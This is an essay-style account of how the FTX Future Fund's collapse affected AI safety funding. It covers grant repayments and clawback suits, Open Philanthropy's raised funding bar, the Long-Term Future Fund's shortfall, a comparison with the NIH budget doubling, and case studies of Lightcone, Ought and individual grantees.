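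The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, decided to repay its grant before anyone had established what the law required. ARC said in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the $1.25 million it had received morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the legal position. It set the money aside until it could find a responsible way to return it, and by 2024 it had returned the money, minus legal and administrative costs.

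ARC called its own decision "particularly straightforward" because it had not spent most of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* page lists a grant of $1.25 million for general support in November 2022. ARC thought the question was harder for organisations that had already spent the money, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started. Many of the new projects described in the previous section were in that position.

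Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that in October 2023 the estate asked the court for permission to subpoena the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, over at least $6.5 million that FTX had paid it in 2022. The payments came between May and September, and the estate complained that the center had not answered its requests for a voluntary account of them, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*. The estate's request was for information and did not establish that the center owed it money. It is unclear whether the center later repaid anything.

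ProPublica agreed in November 2023 to return the money it had received, and Lightcone also settled. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which provides practical support to researchers, returned all its FTX funds after settlement talks.

### Whether grantees should have kept the money

Grantees began arguing almost immediately about whether it was ethical to keep the money. The most forceful argument for returning it compared the money to a stolen car. If a thief takes your car and gives it to a friend, the car is still yours, and the friend cannot keep it just because they would make better use of it. A commenter who made this argument in *Under what conditions should FTX grantees voluntarily return* added that grantees who thought their work justified taking an FTX customer's savings should first have made an equal sacrifice themselves.

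The same commenter accepted that the analogy has limits. Someone who pays a fair price for a stolen car without knowing its history has a much better claim to it, and a grantee who has already done the work has a similar claim to the grant. The argument therefore applied only to money that grantees had neither spent nor irrevocably committed. It also depended on when FTX began misusing customers' deposits, because an honest gift does not become stolen property if the donor later commits a crime.

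Other people thought returning money voluntarily would do harm, because grantees were innocent and their research could do far more good than the same money would do for the average FTX customer. Several readers found this uncomfortably close to the reasoning that might have led Bankman-Fried to take the deposits. One defender replied that fraud destroys the trust that societies depend on, while an innocent person keeping a gift does not.

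There were also practical objections to returning the money. In November 2022 it was unclear who should receive it or whether it would reach customers. A grantee who sent it to the wrong place might have to pay again if the estate demanded it. Some people wanted large funders to repay on behalf of individuals, which would spare those living on their grants. One of them thought the money should come from longtermist budgets, because otherwise FTX's fraud would have moved money towards longtermism at the expense of other causes.

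Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued on 12 November that grantees should not ruin themselves to repay money for work they had already done. In *IMPCO, don't injure yourself by returning FTXFF money*, he compared them to a plumber, who can keep the fee for a job even if the customer turns out to be a crook. But he thought it might make sense for grantees who had not yet borne any costs and could no longer do the work to return some or all of the money, once it was clear that it would reach injured customers. *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks*, a reply, noted that he had mainly discussed money that grantees had already spent. The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about unspent money.

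The case for repayment seems stronger for unspent money. Knowing that a gift probably came from other people's savings is a good reason not to start spending it, and a project's social value does not entitle its staff to decide that strangers should pay for it. Asking someone to repay a salary they earned in good faith is much harder to justify. *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite*, a post on the blog Aceso Under Glass, makes the same distinction. The blogger had received $33,000 and spent all but 20 percent of it before the collapse. She did not think the remainder was hers, but the estate was not returning her calls, so she planned to give the money to Feeding America, a hunger charity, if her post did not get the estate's attention within a month.

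### What customers recovered

ARC had said it might reconsider if customers unexpectedly got all their money back, and in dollar terms most of them did. In May 2024 the estate said it owed creditors about $11.2 billion and expected to have between $14.5 billion and $16.3 billion to distribute, with most creditors also receiving 9 percent interest, according to LAist's *FTX says it will return money to most of its customers*. Under the plan, customers would recover between 127 and 142 percent of their claims, according to the legal blog Back in (the) Black's *Crypto Rally, Poor Stewardship, and Ash to Ash*. The court had approved the plan by October.

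Part of this money came from FTX's stake in Anthropic. FTX had invested $500 million, and in early 2024 its estate sold about two thirds of the stake for $884 million, according to a New York Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). At that price the whole stake was worth about $1.3 billion. The estate sold the rest later that year. The proceeds therefore went to repay FTX's customers, and none of the stake's later rise in value was available to the projects Bankman-Fried had promised to support.

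The percentages still understate customers' losses. The estate valued their holdings at November 2022 prices (McGrath, 2025), so someone who had held bitcoin on the exchange missed most of its later rise. Many customers had also sold their claims to distressed-debt investors before the recovery was clear, according to Axios' *FTX, Alameda ordered to pay $12.7B to creditors* (2024). These customers needed money sooner, and the investors gained from the recovery instead.

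The recovery weakened the argument that returned grants would replace customers' lost deposits. The $70 million that charities had handed over by spring 2024 was about 0.6 percent of what the estate owed, and the estate expected to have billions of dollars left after paying the original claims. By then, an extra dollar from a charity was more likely to go to interest or lower-priority claims than to replace a lost deposit. *Organizations that return FTX funds may be eligible to*, written by someone whose organisation had received a demand, argued that a charity could return its grant and then claim it back as a creditor. A commenter doubted this would work, because the company had received nothing in exchange for its donation and so would owe the charity nothing.

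But grantees had to make decisions in November 2022, when it looked as though customers might lose most of their deposits. Any unpaid grantee with a valid claim would also have had to wait for the 2024 plan, long after they needed the cash for salaries.

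## Why the loss raised the bar for projects FTX had never funded

An AI safety organisation could lose funding because the Future Fund collapsed, even if it had never applied there. The fund's grantees had to look for other funders, and the largest remaining one was Open Philanthropy, which already supported much of the field. Everyone who depended on Open Philanthropy now faced more competition for its grants.

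### How a boom changes the competition for money

Suppose the funders in a field have $120 million a year, and 150 projects each need $1 million. The funders can pay for 120 of them, or 80 percent. Then a new donor adds $88 million a year, and people respond by starting 110 more projects of the same size. The combined $208 million still pays for 80 percent of the 260 projects. If the new donor then disappears, the original funders still have $120 million, but that now covers only 46 percent of the projects.

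The funders support 120 projects both before and after the boom, but not necessarily the same ones. If the newer projects are as good on average as the older ones, and the funders choose purely on merit, about 69 of the original 150 will get money after the collapse, down from 120 before the boom. About 51 older projects lose their funding to newcomers, even though they never received money from the donor who failed. If the newcomers are all weaker than the projects the funders used to support, the older projects lose nothing.

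The funded work may even improve, because funders are choosing the best 120 projects from a longer list. But more people lose out, because 140 projects now go unfunded, compared with 30 before the boom, and many of the 140 have staff.

Real funders can also draw on savings to spend more for a while, or give each project less than it asked for. Open Philanthropy's choice among these options mattered a great deal in late 2022.

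### Open Philanthropy's pause and its call to FTX grantees

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, announced its response in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (Karnofsky, 2022) on 10 November 2022, the day the Future Fund's staff resigned. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but Karnofsky expected it to have many more projects to choose from and therefore to fund a smaller share of them. Some projects it would once have supported might get less money or none.

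Karnofsky also gave reasons for raising Open Philanthropy's funding bar that were unrelated to FTX. Open Philanthropy's capital had shrunk over the previous year, partly because Meta's share price had fallen. The longtermist community was growing and Open Philanthropy had been spending faster, and he expected both trends to continue. Open Philanthropy would therefore have needed to raise its bar somewhat even if FTX had survived. Karnofsky did not estimate how much of the rise came from each cause.

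Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community growth while it worked out a new bar for funding. Karnofsky hoped the pause would last about a month. Open Philanthropy would still honour its existing commitments, pay what its core grantees needed to avoid serious disruption, and make some urgent grants, especially small ones, that seemed very likely to clear the new bar. A month's delay could force other applicants to start laying people off if they had only six weeks' runway.

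In its call for affected grantees, Open Philanthropy said it would judge them by the same standard as its other longtermist applicants, and warned that a sizeable fraction might be unsuccessful. It also planned to give some weight to stability and continuity, which gave a project that already had staff an advantage over an equally good proposal for a new one. People could also apply if they had expected FTX money through a grantee that meant to pass some of it on. One applicant said the instructions were to attach what people had already sent the Future Fund and not to write anything new.

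Open Philanthropy also recommended a total of $753,162 to help individual FTX grantees change careers. This is less than 1 percent of the roughly $90 million that the Future Fund had reportedly left unpaid, but more than a third of what the fund had awarded in its 119 smallest grants up to mid-June. The total excludes grants to affected organisations, which Open Philanthropy listed separately.

### Ranking past grants to find a new bar

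The pause ended around the turn of the year. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023), published on 30 January, describes how Open Philanthropy chose its new bar.

Staff first ranked nearly all the longtermist grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some grants by FTX-linked funders. For any two grants, they asked which they would choose if they could make only one. Each team leader ranked their own team's grants, using rough estimates of impact and a lot of intuition, and Karnofsky merged the lists. Staff sometimes split a large grant into parts, because the first million dollars might do much more for a project than the second.

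They then worked out how much Open Philanthropy could afford to spend. If investments return 5 percent a year after inflation, a funder that spends 8 percent of its starting capital each year will run out of money in about 20 years, and one that spends 5.5 percent will run out in about 50. On $1 billion, those rates come to $80 million and $55 million a year. The planners assumed that longtermist work, which had received about 30 percent of past grants, would get between 30 and 50 percent of all the money available to Open Philanthropy.

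Finally, they divided the ranked list into tiers and compared the cost of funding everything down to each tier. They agreed to fund everything in tier 4 or better. They would also fund tier 5 grants under some conditions, for example if a grant took little time to investigate.

Including FTX-linked grants in the ranking raised the bar for everyone else. A given budget covered a smaller share of the longer list, so a grant that would once have been funded could now fall below the line because former FTX grantees ranked above it. Karnofsky estimated that about 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grantmaking in the previous 18 months, by dollar value, would have reached tier 4, and about 70 percent would have reached tier 5. He suggested 55 percent as a reasonable estimate of how much would have qualified under the new rules.

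Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's total longtermist funding to stay flat or rise, not fall by 45 percent, because there were now so many good projects without a funder. If the budget stayed the same and only 55 percent of it went to the kind of work Open Philanthropy had been supporting, the other 45 percent would be free for other projects, including FTX's former grantees. One reader counted 142 longtermist grants since July 2021, worth about $235 million. By that count, the new bar would have freed a little over $100 million.

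The 55 percent figure is a poor guide to how many grantees were at risk. The ten largest of those 142 grants made up more than half of the money, so the outcome for a few big organisations could change the percentage a lot. Open Philanthropy also could not say whether a grant just above the new bar was two or three times as valuable as one just above the old bar. It had ranked the grants because it found their absolute value so hard to estimate.

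Grantees had trouble finding out how they compared with the bar, because it was defined by reference to particular past grants, which staff knew well and outsiders did not. A reader connected with Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, asked Open Philanthropy to publish the tiers, because uncertainty about later funding was putting off potential founders. Others replied that people would mistake a judgement about one grant for a judgement about a whole organisation. The leaders of a few organisations, including Lightcone, said they would be happy to have their own tiers published. Telling each grantee its tier privately would have avoided most of these problems, but one commenter understood that Open Philanthropy was not doing this. Open Philanthropy expected to end funding for more projects than usual, and said it generally tried to give them time to plan.

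Open Philanthropy was not about to run out of money when it raised its bar. Even if it had roughly doubled its spending, its longtermist capital would have lasted 20 years, which implies that it was spending about 4 percent a year, less than Cook and Corlouer had recommended for AI safety three months earlier. A commenter asked why anyone would plan over 20 to 50 years if AGI might arrive much sooner. Open Philanthropy replied that it might want extra capital just before transformative AI, when it would be clearer what to do, and that even a 10 to 25 percent chance of a longer wait was some reason to save. It also said that it had looked at the projects ranked below the bar and did not think they were good enough to justify spending faster.

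### Whether to rescue projects or let them close

The argument about how much to spend had begun within hours of the November announcement. A forum user called Jakob wanted Open Philanthropy to increase its longtermist spending considerably for about a year. He recalled that Open Philanthropy had long said its grants were limited by a shortage of good projects ready to start. He argued that there were now plenty, already staffed and vetted by people it trusted. He also thought it should act as an "insurer of last resort", because if the community abandoned people who had taken a risk on its behalf, some would leave and future founders would attempt less.

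James Ozden disagreed. He argued that the Future Fund had made its grants when money was plentiful, so its approval did not show that a project was good enough to fund when money was scarce. With technology shares down and a recession likely, many projects might never find another funder, and a year's support would only postpone their closure. He suggested three-month exit grants to help people move on. An exit grant for a project that costs $1 million a year would be $250,000, so a funder could give four such teams time to find new work for the cost of funding one for a year.

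Another commenter, Zachary Rudolph, thought speed mattered more than the total, because staff at a promising organisation would soon start accepting other jobs and later funding might not bring them back. He wanted Open Philanthropy to quickly assess the organisations that had received most of their money from the Future Fund, and to announce that it was doing so. Jakob later agreed that the bar should probably rise somewhat, and suggested asking the Future Fund's former team which grants they were most enthusiastic about.

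Jakob was right that a project with a team in place can be a bargain, because someone has already paid to recruit the staff and set up the organisation. This is a good reason to prefer a former FTX grantee to an equally good new proposal, but not to an organisation that Open Philanthropy was already supporting, which also has a team in place. A large rescue without extra spending would therefore have moved the closures to organisations that had not relied on FTX.

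The case for extra spending depended on whether money would be more plentiful later. If a funder expects its bar to fall in a few years, it should lower the bar somewhat now, because otherwise it will turn down good projects today and fund worse ones later. One commenter, Denkenberger, thought the movement might keep producing billionaires, which would justify continuing to spend at the 2022 level. Karnofsky instead planned on good projects growing faster than the available money for the next few years. Denkenberger's prediction looks better now that people expect very large donations from AI fortunes. But an existing funder would have had to be willing to spend its own savings to cover salaries in 2023 if the new billionaire's money was not going to arrive until 2026.

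Open Philanthropy's compromise seems reasonable given the evidence available that winter. Open Philanthropy gave weight to continuity without promising to save everyone, and it paid some individuals to change course. A larger programme of exit grants, announced in the first week, would probably have been worth the cost, since three months' pay costs much less than a year's operations and people needed to know quickly whether to look for other work.

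### The Long-Term Future Fund runs short

The Long-Term Future Fund ran into the same problem the following summer. By then, its managers had raised their bar for grants twice since November 2022, once because longtermist funding had become scarcer overall and once because the fund itself was short of cash.

Linch and calebp (2023), in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, reported on 29 August that the fund wanted to give out $1 million a month at its new, higher bar. Its recent average had been about $760,000, so it was now receiving more good applications than it used to fund. Grants and a share of running costs would come to $6.2 million over six months. The managers expected $700,000 in donations, and Open Philanthropy had agreed to add two dollars for every dollar donated. The total would be $2.1 million, leaving a gap of $4.1 million.

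The managers attributed the fall in donations largely to FTX's crash and the funding gaps it had left at other longtermist organisations, which were now asking the same donors for money. They also blamed weak technology shares and cryptocurrency prices. Open Philanthropy had provided 40 percent of the fund's money in 2022, and the match replaced its fixed grants. According to the *EA Funds organisational update* (2023), both sides had become keener on an independent fund since the Future Fund closed, partly so that small projects would depend less on a single funder. In the short run, the change made the fund's income less certain just as more people were applying.

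Many of the applicants wanted to continue research they had begun at SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. The Long-Term Future Fund had given the programme $316,000 for an earlier round, so it had helped train people it might now be unable to support. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, thought these applications were better than usual and that many were urgent.

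A reader who organised small projects suggested offering applicants a third of what they had asked for instead of rejecting them. The managers replied that they already adjusted budgets, but worried that applicants would feel unable to refuse an offer too small for the work. Smaller grants can keep more projects going, but a researcher paid a third of a salary is likely to spend much of their time looking for the rest.

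The shortage eased quickly after the fund asked for help. By 13 September it had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, and Linch no longer considered it very short of money for the next six months. By 21 December, donors had given enough to claim the full $3.5 million that Open Philanthropy had offered. The EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund for building the effective altruism community, had used only $1.3 million of an identical offer. The managers admitted that they had spent little time cultivating donors, so some of the gap was probably due to weak fundraising rather than a lack of willing donors. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, when its managers decided to step back, as *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains.

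### A larger case: the doubling of the NIH budget

Nobody has published application and success rates for AI safety funders as a group from before and after the collapse. Much better figures exist for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US biomedical research. Congress doubled the NIH's budget in five years and then almost stopped increasing it.

The NIH budget rose from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, but applicants' chances hardly changed because applications grew almost as fast as awards. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) compares 2003 with the average for 1995 to 1998. Applications for research project grants rose from 24,355 to 34,710 and awards from 7,080 to 10,393, so the success rate rose only from 29 to 30 percent. If awards had then fallen back to 7,080 while applications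 stayed at 34,710, the rate would have been about 20 percent.

The actual squeeze was milder. The budget grew by 3 percent in 2004 and 2.2 percent in 2005, then stopped growing. By 2007 it was worth 6.6 percent less than in 2004 after adjusting for general inflation, or 10.9 percent less by an index of biomedical research costs. In *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) traced what happened to the R01, the grant that usually allows an American biomedical scientist to run a laboratory.

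| R01 grants | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New projects: applications | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 | 20,651 |
| New projects: awards | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 | 3,961 |
| New projects: success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| Renewals: applications | 5,510 | 5,785 | 6,830 | 6,586 |
| Renewals: awards | 2,624 | 2,858 | 2,388 | 2,468 |
| Renewals: success rate | 47.6% | 49.4% | 35.0% | 37.5% |

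Between 2003 and 2006, the NIH cut awards for new projects by 20 percent, while applications rose by 18 percent. If applications had stayed at their 2003 level, the success rate would have fallen from 24.2 to 19.3 percent. It fell to 16.3 percent, so the extra applications account for more than a third of the drop. Laboratories that had won their grants before the boom also found them harder to renew, with their chances falling from one in two in 2003 to about one in three. In 2007 the NIH supported more new projects by cutting the budgets of existing ones.

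Applications rose as the money shrank. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a model in which each scientist wants one grant and can submit no proposals, one or two. A strong scientist needs only one proposal when awards are plentiful but submits a second as insurance when they are scarce, although weaker candidates may give up. Successful applicants for new projects submitted an average of 1.7 proposals per award in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007. The share who won with their original proposal fell from 51 to 28 percent. Scientists spent more time writing applications and had less time to review their colleagues' applications.

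Some of the growth in applications therefore came from the same people applying more often, but the number of applicants also rose. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* counts individual applicants over five-year periods. About 60,000 people applied in the period ending in 2003 and nearly 90,000 in the one ending in 2015, but about 27,500 won a grant in each. The share who succeeded fell from about 46 percent to 31 percent.

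A field can run into trouble when funding merely stops growing. Freeman and Van Reenen use a simple formula for the number of working scientists:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − d) × K(t−1)

Here K is the number of scientists, I is the number who join in a year, and d is the share who leave each year. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5 percent leave annually. It needs 50 new people a year to stay the same size. If it grows by 100 a year until it reaches 1,500, it needs 150 new people in the first year and 170 in the fifth. After that, it needs only 75 a year to stay at 1,500. The field can still afford all its existing staff, but it has less than half as many places for newcomers. People who began training during the growth years, expecting the growth to continue, will find far fewer openings.

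In biomedicine, this fell mainly on postdocs, researchers with doctorates in temporary jobs. Their numbers rose rapidly during the doubling, while the number of scientists running laboratories barely changed. Hur and colleagues found that postdocs stayed longer in these jobs as funding grew, without publishing more on average. Sampat (2023) judged the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best" in *Doubling Down*. The doubling expanded research and brought in many young scientists, but left more people competing for limited grants and jobs.

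The later decline also had other causes. By 2013 the NIH budget was worth 21.7 percent less than in 2003 after inflation, according to *Physician‐scientists in the United States at 2020*. The agency also moved money from outside grants to contracts and its own laboratories. *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US* lists this shift as one reason the success rate for investigator-initiated applications halved between 2000 and 2015. The figures for 2003 to 2006 are therefore better evidence of a boom's effects than those for the following decade.

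### Where the comparison fails

The loss of FTX funding was much more abrupt. The Future Fund disappeared in a week, while the NIH kept almost all of its larger budget and went on making thousands of awards a year. Many FTX grantees also lost money they had already been awarded, whereas NIH applicants mostly lost the chance of a future grant.

The boom in AI safety was also much shorter than the NIH doubling, which lasted five years, long enough for students to choose a doctorate and begin a scientific career because of it. The Future Fund lasted eight and a half months, and many of its grantees had only recently left other work, which some could go back to. AI safety researchers could also look for jobs at AI companies. The extra competition may therefore have faded faster than it did in biomedicine, although training programmes such as SERI MATS kept bringing in new people.

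The NIH could not spend more than Congress gave it, whereas Open Philanthropy had savings and could choose how quickly to spend them. The higher bar in AI safety was therefore partly a decision about how much to keep for later, and a funder with a different view of the future could have set it lower. The fall in Meta's shares, one of the original reasons for raising the bar, also reversed, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Karnofsky's January post.

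## What became of the people and organisations

FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, according to a New York Times count cited in *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a news summary from December 2022. The total probably includes FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic, which would leave about $30 million for the other organisations. Few of these organisations have described in detail what happened to them afterwards. Lightcone Infrastructure is an exception because it has repeatedly had to ask the public for money and has explained its finances each time.

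### Why Lightcone took the money

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, already thought Bankman-Fried was dishonest when Lightcone took Future Fund money. In a comment under the resignation letter from Beckstead and colleagues, he wrote that he was willing to accept money from people he considered immoral if they gave it openly and willingly. He preferred FTX's money to Open Philanthropy's because taking it would leave Open Philanthropy with more to spend on other good projects, and because he expected FTX to give Lightcone more freedom.

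Another commenter suggested that grantees with doubts about a donor should publish them when they accept the grant. This would have helped other grantees decide how far to rely on FTX. But Habryka said almost everyone who had warned him about Bankman-Fried seemed afraid of retaliation and had asked him to keep the details confidential, so probably few of them would have published their doubts.

Habryka was more cautious about debt. When Lightcone bought property in 2022, he steered it towards a different lender because borrowing from FTX would have tied Lightcone to it for years. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, provided the mortgage. If FTX had been the lender, Lightcone would have owed the mortgage to a bankruptcy estate.

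Lightcone received about $4 million in grants from FTX during 2022, twice the amount on the fund's June list. Habryka said Lightcone had spent almost all of this by November on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum (a sister site for technical research) and the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace in Berkeley.

Lightcone bought the property, a Berkeley hotel, for $16.5 million and renovated it for about $6 million. It became Lighthaven, a campus for conferences and research programmes. The sale closed on 4 November, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy. FTX had put up a $1 million deposit for the purchase. The deposit was due back around that time, but the company holding it could not reach anyone at FTX to return it.

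Lighthaven was the largest commitment Lightcone made during the boom, but a total of FTX's unpaid grants would not include it, because FTX gave no grant for the campus itself. In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising appeal from late 2024, Habryka wrote that FTX had encouraged Lightcone to "expand aggressively", and that he had therefore never planned for the campus to cover its own costs. He later guessed that nobody would have risked funding it if FTX had not existed, although he thought the project had turned out to be worthwhile.

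### How Lightcone shrank and settled

By early 2023 Lightcone had paid its renovation bills and run out of money, and it stayed in the red until about the third quarter. It closed the Lightcone Offices early that year. In *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding*, Habryka asked for $3 million to $6 million for the next 12 months and said that money had been tight since FTX collapsed.

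Lightcone's annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million during 2023. Some of the $8 million probably went to the renovation, because Lightcone's other spending had averaged only about $2.3 million a year between 2020 and early 2023. The core team did not shrink nearly as much as the budget. Lightcone had added about one person a year since it began, and it still had seven core staff in late 2024.

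The staff bore much of the cost, and by late 2024 their salaries had averaged about half the usual level for six to eight months. Habryka was taking no salary and had donated about $300,000 to Lightcone at the end of the previous year. He did not expect the low pay to last, because he thought his colleagues could earn about three times as much elsewhere. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, also helped, each giving $1 million in 2023.

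FTX's estate sued Lightcone for the $4 million in grants and the $1 million deposit, which Habryka said Lightcone had never owned. Lightcone had offered about $700,000 of its roughly $900,000 in cash and other assets, but the estate rejected this without a counteroffer. The claim also reached the Center for Applied Rationality, a charity that runs workshops on reasoning, because Lightcone was legally part of it. Habryka had spent months choosing a lawyer, and every lawyer he interviewed advised him not to reply to the estate yet. He later thought that following this advice had been a mistake.

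By late 2024 Lightcone had agreed to pay $1.7 million to settle and had spent roughly $600,000 on legal fees, about 15 percent of its original $4 million in grants. The grants therefore left it only about $1.7 million better off, and it had to find the other $2.3 million after spending them.

Tallinn and the parent organisation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid the settlement as an advance on later donations. To clear the advance, Tallinn would pay Lightcone only half of what the fund's advisers recommended until the amount withheld reached $1.29 million. That would take about $2.6 million of recommendations.

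The case also delayed other work. Habryka said he had spent most of his energy for a year on the legal defence. He had registered a separate nonprofit for future projects, but by the time of the lawsuit it had done nothing more substantial than deposit $50 in a bank account. He had also wanted to build a research institute to replace Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed, but thought an organisation in litigation with FTX was unsuitable to host it.

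FTX was one reason Lightcone was short of money. Another was that Good Ventures had stopped accepting recommendations to fund it from Open Philanthropy, previously one of Lightcone's three main funders. Habryka attributed this to concern about Dustin Moskovitz's reputation and to a decision not to support "rationality community building". He believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong well worth funding. He estimated that Lightcone had lost two thirds of its 2022 funding sources, and that repaying Tallinn's advance would take up another sixth.

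Lighthaven did better than Lightcone had planned, as the campus accounts show.

| Lighthaven | 2024, planned | 2024, actual | 2025, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage interest | $1.0M | $1.0M | $1.0M |
| Other costs | $0.8M | $1.6M | $2.6M |
| Revenue | $1.0M | $1.8M | $3.2M |
| Shortfall | $0.8M | $0.8M | $0.4M |

Customers covered almost 90 percent of its costs in 2025. But in late 2024, Lightcone had only about $200,000 in the bank when a $1 million interest payment was due, and it had to negotiate a delay until March 2025.

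In *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Pollock commented on how much money Lightcone had received for a nonprofit in a young field, and on its decision to spend so much of it, including on a hotel. The $1 million a year in interest supports this criticism, because Lightcone has to pay it even in a bad year. But the accounts also show that owning the building was less reckless than the purchase price suggests, because the old offices had cost about $1 million a year and brought in little money, while event organisers now pay to use Lighthaven.

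Lightcone Infrastructure reported in December 2025 that LessWrong had received almost twice as many visitors that year as in previous years. Lightcone had also built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. It needed about $2 million for 2026, and Habryka expected to close the organisation and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. By June 2026 its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* page showed $1,457,155, just above that threshold.

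### Ought became a company

The Future Fund had awarded the nonprofit research lab Ought $5 million to build Elicit, an AI research assistant. This was more than half of the roughly $9 million in philanthropic funding that the EA Forum's entry on Ought listed by July 2022. Open Philanthropy had supplied most of the rest, more than $3.1 million.

In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose. The board sold Ought's intellectual property to the new company after an independent valuation, and most of the staff moved there. Elicit had raised $9 million, about as much as all the philanthropic funding on the forum's list. Ought kept a stake in the company. It expected to do very little for the next few years but might resume work if Elicit made a profit for its investors.

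The board said the change would help Elicit raise money and grow, and did not mention FTX, so it might have made the same choice if FTX had survived. Still, outside investment became more attractive once philanthropic money was harder to get. A company with a product could raise such investment, an option most AI safety nonprofits lacked because they had nothing to sell.

Elicit's product and much of its team survived, but they now depend on customers and investors. The FTX Future Fund (2022) had supported Elicit partly as research into supervising AI systems by checking how they reach an answer as well as the answer. Elicit now sells literature searches, systematic reviews and cited reports to scientists, and advertises that more than 5 million researchers trust it. Better tools for scientists may also help AI safety, but the company has to build what its customers will pay for.

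### Grantees who could stop easily

The Alignment Research Center found it fairly easy to give up its grant, because it had not spent most of the money and had other supporters willing to replace it. The loss was also manageable for the freelance researcher behind Aceso Under Glass, who had received two grants in the summer of 2022 to find and train research analysts and assistants. She stopped the project when she heard FTX was in trouble. She was used to irregular client work and kept savings for the gaps.

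The blogger credited this to the earlier decisions that had made the money easy to give up. She also described a woman who had quit her job and moved to another country, assuming FTX money would always be there, and then had to pay to move home and start again. The blogger thought this would have been a foolish decision even without the fraud, but did not think the woman owed anyone the money she had spent on moving.

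The two women's experiences differ mainly in what they had given up to do the work. The freelancer lost one project but kept her livelihood. The woman who moved had given up her job and her home, and stopping the project could not bring them back.

### A student whose grant never came

Korbinian Kettnaker, a Cambridge student who had started his doctorate in October 2022, told Reuters he had to drop out. Howcroft (2023) reported in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that the Future Fund had awarded him $158,000 towards fees of about £27,000 a year and a yearly stipend of £18,000. At those rates the grant would have covered only about three years of the four-year degree, so he would probably have needed more money even if FTX had paid in full.

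The grant had not arrived by November, but Kettnaker expected it before his first end-of-term bill. When he read about FTX's collapse, he did not immediately realise that it affected him. His college gave him until 31 January, less than 12 weeks after the bankruptcy, to find other funding. He could not find any, asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February.

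Kettnaker's case shows how much the timing of payment mattered. If the fund had paid him a year's funding before he enrolled, he would have had until the following autumn to find another funder, although he might have worried about a clawback. Another student, who asked Howcroft not to use their name, had received more than $150,000 and was trying to give it back.

### How many people made costly career changes

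Nobody has counted the people who took a serious career risk because of FTX money. In a 2026 forum discussion about Anthropic's expected stock market listing, a commenter recalled that many people had quit their jobs to start AI safety organisations and that the money had then disappeared. With no survey or list of names to go on, the commenter guessed that "maybe 100s" had made costly, hard-to-reverse choices that they would regret without FTX's money.

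The guess looks high against the Future Fund's June figures if it counts only people with their own grants for AI safety work. By then the fund had made 76 AI grants, some of them to established organisations, and just over 30 grants in all subjects for developing talent or changing careers. The student who spoke anonymously to Howcroft believed that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000, based on the numbers in online groups and forums. But the fund had awarded only 119 grants of any kind below $50,000 by mid-June. More students could have received grants later or through other organisations, although a summer of paid research rarely involves giving up much to change careers.

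The guess is more plausible if it includes people whom grantees hired and people who left jobs because they expected to find funding, since lists of grants would omit both groups. The total could therefore be in the hundreds, but it could also be much lower.

### What lasted and what had to be paid for again

Skills and finished research were the safest things to fund. ML Safety Scholars was a nine-week summer course, so it would have ended before FTX failed, and students could keep what they had learned even if nobody funded another course. AI Impacts, a research group, had an award of up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey that asked AI experts when machines would outperform people. Once survey answers are published, anyone can use them without paying to collect them again. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute had $200,000 to develop Squiggle, a programming language for estimates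 that involve probabilities. Software can largely be reused in the same way, but someone has to keep maintaining a language if people are to rely on it.

A field benefits from people's skills only if they stay in it, and a graduate who learns machine learning on an AI safety grant may later take an ordinary software job. Lionel Levine, the mathematician whose alignment project the fund supported, already had a post at Cornell, but students and collaborators joining him would have been more likely to depend on the grant for their pay.

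Teams are harder to preserve because their members need salaries every month, and a funder cannot quickly replace their experience of working together. Most of Ought's staff stayed together by moving to a company. Lightcone's staff stayed together partly by accepting half pay. Both teams had worked together for years, and a newly formed group would have had less reason to make such sacrifices.

Offices and events usually need new money every year. Lightcone's old offices lasted only until early 2023, though some of their benefits may have continued, because Lightcone had once given free workspace to the research training programme SERI MATS. Like a conference, the Atlas Fellowship would have needed more money for each new group of students. Lightcone could, however, rent out or sell Lighthaven, although its conversion to a conference campus made the resale value uncertain.

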